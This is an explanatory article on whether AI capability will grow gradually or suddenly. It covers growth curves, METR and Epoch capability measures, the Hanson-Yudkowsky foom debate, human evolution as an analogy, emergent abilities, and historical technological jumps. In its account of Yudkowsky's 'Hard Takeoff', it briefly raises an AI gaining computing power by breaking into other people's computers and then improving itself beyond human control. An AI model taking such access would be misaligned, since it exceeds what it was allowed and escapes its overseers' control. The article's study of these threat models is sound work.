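# Will AI capability grow gradually or suddenly, and does human progress delay the point at which AI surpasses humans?

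## What do "gradual", "accelerating" and "sudden" mean, and what would it be for AI to surpass humans?

AI forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how fast it will move from one level to the next. Much of the argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Forecasters disagree about whether AI's ability will grow in small steps, at an accelerating rate or in one sudden jump. They also disagree about how human progress affects the forecast, since people learn, build better tools and may one day enhance their own minds. Whether such gains postpone the date at which AI overtakes humans depends on how AI grows, because an improvement that would delay that date by years if AI grew slowly might delay it by only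 days if AI grew explosively.

Capability here means what a system or a person can accomplish. It does not include how much people use that ability or how much it changes the economy.

### Four shapes of growth

Suppose four AI systems all start with a score of 1 on some imaginary scale.

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 a year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.99 |
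| Exponential (doubles every year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| Hyperbolic (infinite at year 6) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 60 | 600 |
| Jump (adds 1 a year, and 19 extra once) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 25 | 25.9 | 25.99 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. In exponential growth, the rate of gain is proportional to the current level (dx/dt = rx), so the doubling time stays constant. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, its rate of gain is proportional to the square of the level (dx/dt = x²/6), so the doublings take 3 years, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on, which adds up to six years. Nothing real can grow to infinity, because some necessary resource would run out first, so real growth must stop following this rule by that date at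 the latest.

A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. Forecasters usually state its size in years of ordinary progress. For example, the system in the bottom row reaches 24 in year 4. On its old trend it would have reached 24 in year 23, so the jump is 19 years. In a milder kind of break, the growth rate rises sharply from one day to the next, but the level itself doesn't jump.

For most of its history, the hyperbolic system has the lowest value of the four, and it catches up with the linear one only in year 5. It then goes from 60 to 600 in about 33 days, passing through every value in between and following the same rule as before. Growth can therefore be continuous and still be arbitrarily fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre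 away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to progress without a jump, taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

The distinction still matters in practice because, on a continuous curve, people can study a slightly weaker system before the dangerous one exists. If the curve is very steep, they may have only a few weeks to do so. Observers also see only the systems that companies release, not the whole curve. Someone who checked the hyperbolic system in year 5 and again at 5.99 would see capability rise from 6 to 600 and would reasonably report a jump.

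### Arrival, takeoff and the world outside

"Fast" can also refer to how soon advanced AI arrives, how quickly it improves once it is near human level, or how quickly the world changes as a result. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI agree with those who worry more that it will arrive very soon, but expect it to transform the world very slowly.

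Cotra brings out the disagreement by assuming a fixed date, 2028, when AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly moves, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI cannot accelerate so sharply until it has also automated the factories and supply chains behind it, and the same transformation takes some years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid stagnating.

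*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it begins to show in productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

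Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow, so a two-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in theirs. Neither scheme specifies exactly when a takeoff begins, because "human level" is vague.

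The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this. By his definition, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the most dramatic economic event in history. A purely hyperbolic economy, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would also count as slow, because its four-year doubling ends two years before its one-year doubling begins. Christiano's test measures whether the world gets a period of visible, extraordinary change before an even faster one.

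AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for cases that failed that test on any timescale, meaning a doubling with no earlier doubling at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the preceding six millennia, around the beginning of agriculture. Output figures for those periods are very rough, so this is weak evidence for either side. Christiano at first put the chance of fast takeoff, by the one-year test, at 30%. In the discussion around *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the estimate had risen to 40–50%, with nearly all the added probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast.

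An economic test such as Christiano's could date the takeoff too late or miss it entirely, because output can lag behind capability. Laws, habits and slow construction could hold growth down while AI in the laboratory goes far beyond human level.

### Which humans?

The claim that AI surpasses humans is incomplete until we specify which humans. The human frontier is the best those humans can do at a given date with a stated set of tools, and the crossing point is the date when AI first exceeds it.

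The lowest standard in common use is the ordinary person. One definition of high-level machine intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues trace to an expert survey, requires systems that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Another definition requires an AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A much higher standard than any individual is humanity as a whole, which has millions of specialists and institutions that let them build on each other's work. Bostrom treated these levels as separate points on one curve. In the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, machine intelligence passes human level, then a "crossover" at which most of the effort that improves the system comes from the system itself, then the combined ability of human civilisation, and finally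 "strong superintelligence".

Whether AI has surpassed humans depends partly on which tools the humans may use. An expert with a computer and a library can do far more than the same expert without them, and allowing those tools is generally considered fair. But if the expert may also use AI, the level AI has to beat rises with every AI release. AI alone then surpasses the expert using AI only when the expert no longer contributes anything useful, which could be long after AI surpasses that expert working unaided.

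Even within one profession, whether an AI surpasses humans depends greatly on which humans it is compared with. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how long different people took to fix problems in software belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Outside contractors, who were skilled programmers, took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An AI whose time fell between those of the two groups would have surpassed the contractors but not the maintainers.

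The wording of the milestone can matter just as much. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, so neither date is much use as a prediction now, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because the two milestones sound so similar.

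The time between reaching a low standard and a high one depends on the growth curve. The exponential system in the table takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold from any starting level. The hyperbolic system takes 33 days to grow from 60 to 600.

### Two measuring sticks

Real forecasts need real measurements, and two have become standard. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from questions that take a person a few seconds (which of these files is a shell script?) to projects of eight hours and more, such as making a financial program run thirty times faster. They paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the longer ones, threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools, and took the typical time of those who succeeded as the length of the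 task. METR staff timed the shortest tasks. The researchers then ran each AI on the tasks about eight times and fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's horizon, β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β close to 1, so the model's odds of success were roughly h divided by t. On a four-hour task, its odds were about one to four, which is a 20% chance of success.

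A horizon of ten hours means that an AI can replace ten hours of human labour, not that it can work alone for ten hours (METR, 2026). The AI may need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human timings are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in those timings as large as the ordinary spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the estimated rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon.

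The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Any one benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) stops being informative once the best systems score near 100%, so the index combines 41 benchmarks. Where the same systems have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder. From many such overlaps, a computer can estimate a difficulty for every benchmark and a capability for every AI. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. With α at 1, an AI that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it.

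The numbers on this scale are a matter of convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and one version of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but the developers could have chosen 0 and 1 instead.

### The missing unit

Over the same years, time horizons plotted in hours rise ever more steeply, while the Epoch index rises in a nearly straight line. There may be no correct choice between the two measures, because capability has no natural unit.

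The growth table illustrates the difficulty. Replacing each number in the exponential row with the count of doublings since the start gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is a straight line. Replacing each value x in the hyperbolic row with 6 − 6/x gives the same sequence and turns infinity into a ceiling of 6. Neither change alters which of two scores is higher. If the original scale is no better a measure of capability than the new one, then there is no fact about whether the growth is exponential, hyperbolic or linear.

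Physics has a theory of heat that defines equal steps in temperature, but no such theory exists for AI capability. The size of a step on the Epoch index depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, apart from shift and stretch. Another plausible curve would space the systems differently. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in raw score. Raw scores have therefore risen in roughly straight lines, with a steeper stretch from 2024, while horizons have grown exponentially.

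Hours are a real unit with a true zero, which makes the time horizon the best candidate for a natural scale, but capability probably isn't proportional to hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The data don't rule this out, but few people would accept it. More likely, the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty for them, so steady gains in ability show up as exponential gains in hours. METR's maintainers were up to 18 times as fast as its contractors, but hardly anyone would call them 18 times as capable.

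The argument defeats claims about how fast capability in general is growing, but not claims about a particular quantity that someone cares about for its own sake. An employer who wants to know how much paid labour AI can replace may reasonably measure this in hours, and an investor may reasonably measure it in dollars. "Time horizons are growing exponentially" is a factual statement with a clear meaning, but going from there to "AI is getting exponentially more capable" requires choosing a scale for capability.

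Several kinds of claim about capability stay true however the scale is stretched, as long as higher levels stay higher. If one system is more capable than another, it remains so. The date when AI surpasses humans also stays the same, because stretching the scale moves the AI and human curves together, so they still cross on the same day. Time lags don't change either, such as one company's systems reaching a given level eight months after another's.

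Claims that growth is accelerating do not hold up, nor do claims that one system is twice as capable as another or that the gap between AI and humans is closing at a steady rate. Even the size of a jump depends on how the earlier trend is extended. The jumping system in the table went from 2 in year 1 to 4 in year 3 before it jumped to 24. That jump was worth 19 years of progress if the earlier trend is extended as a straight line, but only about four if it is extended as a doubling every two years, which fits those two points equally well.

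### More than one ladder

Claims about when AI will surpass humans are therefore more reliable than claims about the shape of its growth. But they still require measuring humans and AI on a single scale, and there is good evidence that this doesn't work. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and no better than chance on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Many AI systems show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both results, whatever its units.

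*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) instead uses four scales, and places nine grades of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts, on the same scales as AI systems. On scientific knowledge, AI had already passed every human grade, though the researchers caution that these tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On long practical tasks, the best systems were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026, and on the current trend would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person, and would reach the level of a domain expert in spring 2027 and a top performer in mid-2028.

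Those dates are uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark and had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. In four of their ten runs, the human grades came out differently, and the best AI systems had not yet matched the average person on puzzles. The unevenness is much better supported, because it is visible in the raw scores.

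If ability is measured on several scales, there are several points at which AI could surpass humans, and which one matters depends on the question. The last is probably the most relevant to when human work will lose its economic value, since people can move to whatever they still do best. The earliest may matter more for danger. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could pose serious risks in hacking, biology or persuasion while it still falls short of general intelligence by any definition.

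## Do AI systems start with little ability and accumulate it, or does ability arrive all at once?

How suddenly AI surpasses humans depends partly on what ability consists of. If it consists mostly of many separate skills and facts, a new system has to acquire them piece by piece, so it should improve slowly and visibly. If ability comes mostly from a few general principles, a system may look unimpressive until its developers find the last of them, and then improve very quickly.

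The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their name for a fast, local takeoff, in which a single system goes from unremarkable to far more capable than everyone else within weeks or hours.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the tools private instead of selling them, uses each improved tool to improve the rest, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work. Tools often help improve other tools, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By his count, only three in human history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world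 economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have changed the outcome much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

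Hanson thinks minds work the same way. He takes "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average, and he thinks both brains and software do those tasks by combining specialised parts, or modules. A system with broad ability needs thousands of good modules, so an engineer could not improve its intelligence as a whole by changing any one part.

A new project also has to catch up with a world that is improving. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's ability to innovate and doubles its own ability every month. If the world's ability doubles every fifteen years, the project catches up in ten months. If the project's methods leak out and the world's ability starts doubling every month and a half, catching up takes thirty months. If the world's ability also doubles every month, the project never catches up. Hanson asked why one small team would improve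 so much faster than everyone else, when everyone else is also trying to innovate and can buy the best tools on the market.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that very large advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each rare. Foom would need all three at once. But the combination may be more likely than it sounds, because an AI that could improve itself might make advances that are both large and broad.

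### The last gear

Yudkowsky thought that specialised skills depend on general machinery. The abilities a biologist uses to learn, plan and form abstract ideas would be useful in many other professions. An AI that could do biology research as people do should therefore be able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only biology research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

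In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) described several ways an AI might improve abruptly. A few last changes to its design might turn a passable mind into a superb one. A slowly improving AI might also gain thousands of times more computing power, by renting it or by breaking into other people's computers. This would require no new principle, and every later improvement would then run on the larger machine. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI could improve itself by doing original AI research.

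He also gave a reason why the rest of the world wouldn't keep up. The AI programs of 2008 had little in common. If two of them were shown the same apple, he argued, each would store what it learned in a form the other couldn't use, and an improvement to one program's code would be useless to the other. The benefits of an advance would therefore stay with the system that made it.

Yudkowsky listed the futures his theory allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a system that does many tasks well but can't improve itself. They use huge amounts of hardware to raise its ability fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as the human average. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and accepted that it would count against him to some degree if it happened.

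### Chimpanzees and humans

The human species is the best-known evidence for a threshold. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees make only simple tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises a later debate, notes that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with far smaller consequences. Perhaps AI developers will likewise get modest results from enlarging their systems several times, and then enormous results from enlarging them once more.

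The same essay uses this to estimate a warning time. If the 500 million years since complex animals appeared correspond to the history of AI since 1955, then seven million years correspond to about one year. The essay calls this comparison forced, since there is no reason to expect the two processes to keep the same proportions.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that human evolution only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because several million years is long enough for many separate adaptations. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that skill at predicting other individuals led to better models of oneself, then to language, then to politics, and then to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. On this account, each improvement increased the value of the next, and no single final change produced human intelligence.

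Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made a more careful argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should shrink the brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This counts against the view that each equal step in intelligence needs many times more hardware than the one before. But brains would also have grown during a long period of steady returns, so the argument doesn't establish a sharp threshold.

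Paul Christiano replied that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, never for doing science or inventing technology. Small changes might therefore have made them much better at technology, but selection didn't reward those changes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow steadily. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument".

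Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build them. He conceded that ability should grow somewhat differently when people are trying to make a system general.

As a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* observed, the disagreement then comes down to whether AI developers would miss simple changes with large effects. They sometimes do. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%, months after the model had become available. But this improved performance on one kind of problem, and other developers could copy it the same day.

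Christiano's argument is convincing for abilities that companies are trying to improve, but much less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to improve or even measuring. He says himself that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them.

### Did brains or culture make the difference?

Both mostly treat the human leap as a change in individual minds. Many anthropologists attribute more of it to culture, the knowledge and customs that people learn from one another. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving physical objects, but much better at social ones. Skill at learning from others may therefore explain much of what humans achieved later.

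Culture can also give people abilities that none of them could have worked out alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Any poison left in the root can do serious harm over many years, even in amounts too small to taste, so an individual cook could not easily discover how much processing is enough.

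Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used this account to argue that the human leap has no equivalent in AI. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genes go through one round of selection. Pope estimated that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Humans took off when they began to pass on the kind of learning that earlier species had lost. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AI sped up AI research, but saw no support for it in human evolution.

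Jan Kulveit's reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology by pointing out that other animals also pass on much of what they learn. Young monkeys copy their parents, and about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of the monkey brain respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same. If animals could already pass on what they learned, something else must explain the human leap in ability. Kulveit suggests that culture itself may have been the discontinuity, because it started a second, much faster kind of evolution in which ideas spread and change from brain to brain. Something comparable might happen among AI systems.

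Other research makes a purely cultural explanation less plausible. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) simulated populations that learned in different ways. On hard tasks, the best populations were made up of highly intelligent individuals who seldom invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. Intelligence and culture each made the other more valuable. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes a stepwise transition to the hunter-gatherer way of life, which fits a cascade better than a single breakthrough.

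The human case therefore shows that abilities can grow very fast by evolutionary standards. We can't infer from it whether AI will cross a threshold, because biologists still disagree about which threshold humans crossed, if any. The cultural account emphasizes the transfer of knowledge, in which AI differs greatly from humans. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since we can talk and write but can't make thousands of copies of Einstein who read one another's thoughts.

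### Training once and copying many times

Most leading AI systems today are built around large language models, networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the model produces gibberish. The training program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can write in many languages, answer chemistry questions and produce computer code. Developers then train it further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers.

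Each new language model starts with no ability and accumulates it over weeks or months, mostly before any customer uses the model. Much of what it learns comes from knowledge that people spent centuries recording, so it doesn't need to repeat their experiments or careers.

A finished model is a computer file that can be copied in minutes. A person needs about two decades to acquire an adult's knowledge, and the next person has to start again. If training one surgeon takes T years of effort, training n surgeons takes about nT. For AI, the total is closer to T + nc, where c is the small effort of installing another copy. Once one copy can do a job, the number of copies that can do it depends mainly on the available hardware.

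Copying a model also copies its weaknesses, and what one copy works out for a customer doesn't automatically reach the others. Kulveit illustrated this in 2023 by suggesting that readers explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new chat and check whether the model still knew it. Companies have since given models notes to reread in later conversations, but this usually leaves the weights unchanged. Developers have also mostly trained each new generation from scratch, though often partly on text from older models.

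Ability accumulates within each training run and also from one generation of models to the next, as developers add computing power, data and better methods. The public sees only the change between generations, so an ability that grew gradually during training can reach millions of people in a single day.

### Who was right?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checked the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 against what happened later and judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall.

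Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to build an intelligent system by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson admired Cyc, but Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world, and later AI systems did not build on it. The success of those later systems also supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on generality, because one fairly simple training method now produces competence in law, programming and biology without engineers building a module for each.

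Hanson was right that knowledge matters a great deal, though he backed the wrong way to supply it. Language models get much of their ability from the large quantity of human writing they are trained on. He was also right that hardware matters. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. But the computing power used in training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and according to the scorecard, this growth accounts for most of the progress.

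Hanson was mostly right that advances would spread. He had predicted that AI designs would converge, as designs for most new technologies do, and the field settled largely on one design, the transformer. An improvement to it can help many companies with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about whether learned knowledge would spread. Some readers of the scorecard pointed out that nobody can directly copy what one language model knows into another unless the two share much of their training. The usual method is to train the second model on examples written by the first, which is slower than copying but faster than educating a person.

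In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson argued that the new models did not support foom, because the best systems were only slightly ahead of the second and third best and did essentially nothing to improve themselves. The small gap between the top systems is still good evidence against a lone project getting far ahead of everyone else, but the point about self-improvement is out of date because AI systems now contribute to AI research.

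So far, language models have developed much as in a scenario Yudkowsky thought possible but unlikely, in which developers who only partly understand their systems improve them by using enormous amounts of hardware. This is evidence against any threshold below the present level of ability. It is weaker evidence about the threshold he considered most important, the point at which an AI can carry out AI research by itself.

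### Sudden scores from steady improvement

For a time, language models seemed to provide evidence of thresholds. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at that size.

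Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. An addition problem usually earns a point only if every digit is correct. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved two scoring rules, both of which can make gradual improvement look like a jump. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

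If a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. In the following invented example, each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one step | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 17% | 43% | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
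| Success on a 100-step task | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.7% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Steps completed half the time | 4 | 8 | 17 | 34 | 69 | 138 | 277 |

In tests of single steps, progress appears to almost stop after the fourth model. On the 100-step task, the first three models look useless, and then success climbs from under 2% to 61% within three generations. The length of task that a model completes half the time doubles with every generation. All three results come from the same steady fall in errors.

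The jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done, because a program that completes 99 of the 100 steps in a bank transfer has not transferred the money. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that people can often predict such a jump by measuring the individual steps. The same applies to dangerous tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A long record of complete failure on such a task is weak evidence of safety if the error rate per step is falling.

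Scoring doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This was still true when they used smoother scoring rules.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that chance can also cause jumps. They trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into one group that learned the skill well and another that hardly learned it. The share of successful runs changed smoothly as model size increased, but any single series of models could appear to jump when one run happened to succeed. Companies can afford very few training runs at the largest scale, so they could see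 a real jump in a particular system even if the odds of success were rising gradually.

Toby Ord's 2025 paper *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* tested whether real systems behave like the table. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's results fairly well. Under that rule, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. The rule also makes the leap from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 less puzzling, because a rise in the time horizon from 293 to 719 minutes would require the failure rate to fall by about 59%, only a little more than one column's progress in the table.

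The assumption that errors are independent is too simple, however. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet larger models stayed correct for many more steps than smaller ones that were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem. A change in training can therefore lengthen the tasks a model completes by much more than its single-step score would suggest.

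## How often has technology jumped, and how long has AI taken to pass from weak to superhuman play?

The more rarely technologies have leapt decades ahead of their earlier trends, the stronger the reason needed to think AI will be different and jump suddenly. The most detailed attempt to count such leaps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which substantially updated it in 2020.

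### Counting jumps

The researchers began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. They found these through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions. For each invention, they looked for a measure of progress, such as how many pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and assembled its historical record. This gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

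The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came, and called it large if it was at least 100 years ahead. They called it robust if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends studied. Fifteen trends contained a large jump, and 12 (32%) contained one that was both large and robust. The large, robust jumps came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

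The 32% figure overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers were looking for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. The author judged that 12 of them had made a big jump, and guessed that about four of those, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These judgments are rough because they came mostly from reading encyclopedia entries. Both investigations suggest that a given technology has about one chance in a thousand of a large, robust jump in any one year. But such jumps matter more than their rarity suggests, since they accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in AI Impacts' trends.

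### A bomb and a drug

Nuclear weapons produced a jump in the power of explosives. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best figure doubled twice, from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, raised it to about 4,500, or eleven more doublings, which would have taken more than five thousand years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than three thousand on other readings of the earlier trend.

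Nuclear weapons greatly increased what a single aircraft could destroy, but they brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Building one more bomb of the 1945 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no similar jump in syphilis, although penicillin is reputed to have caused one because the disease declined steeply in the United States in the 1940s. The largest sudden fall in deaths equalled only five years of earlier progress, and the largest sudden fall in reported cases equalled four. The fall in deaths came around 1940, two years before the country had enough of its own penicillin to treat ten people.

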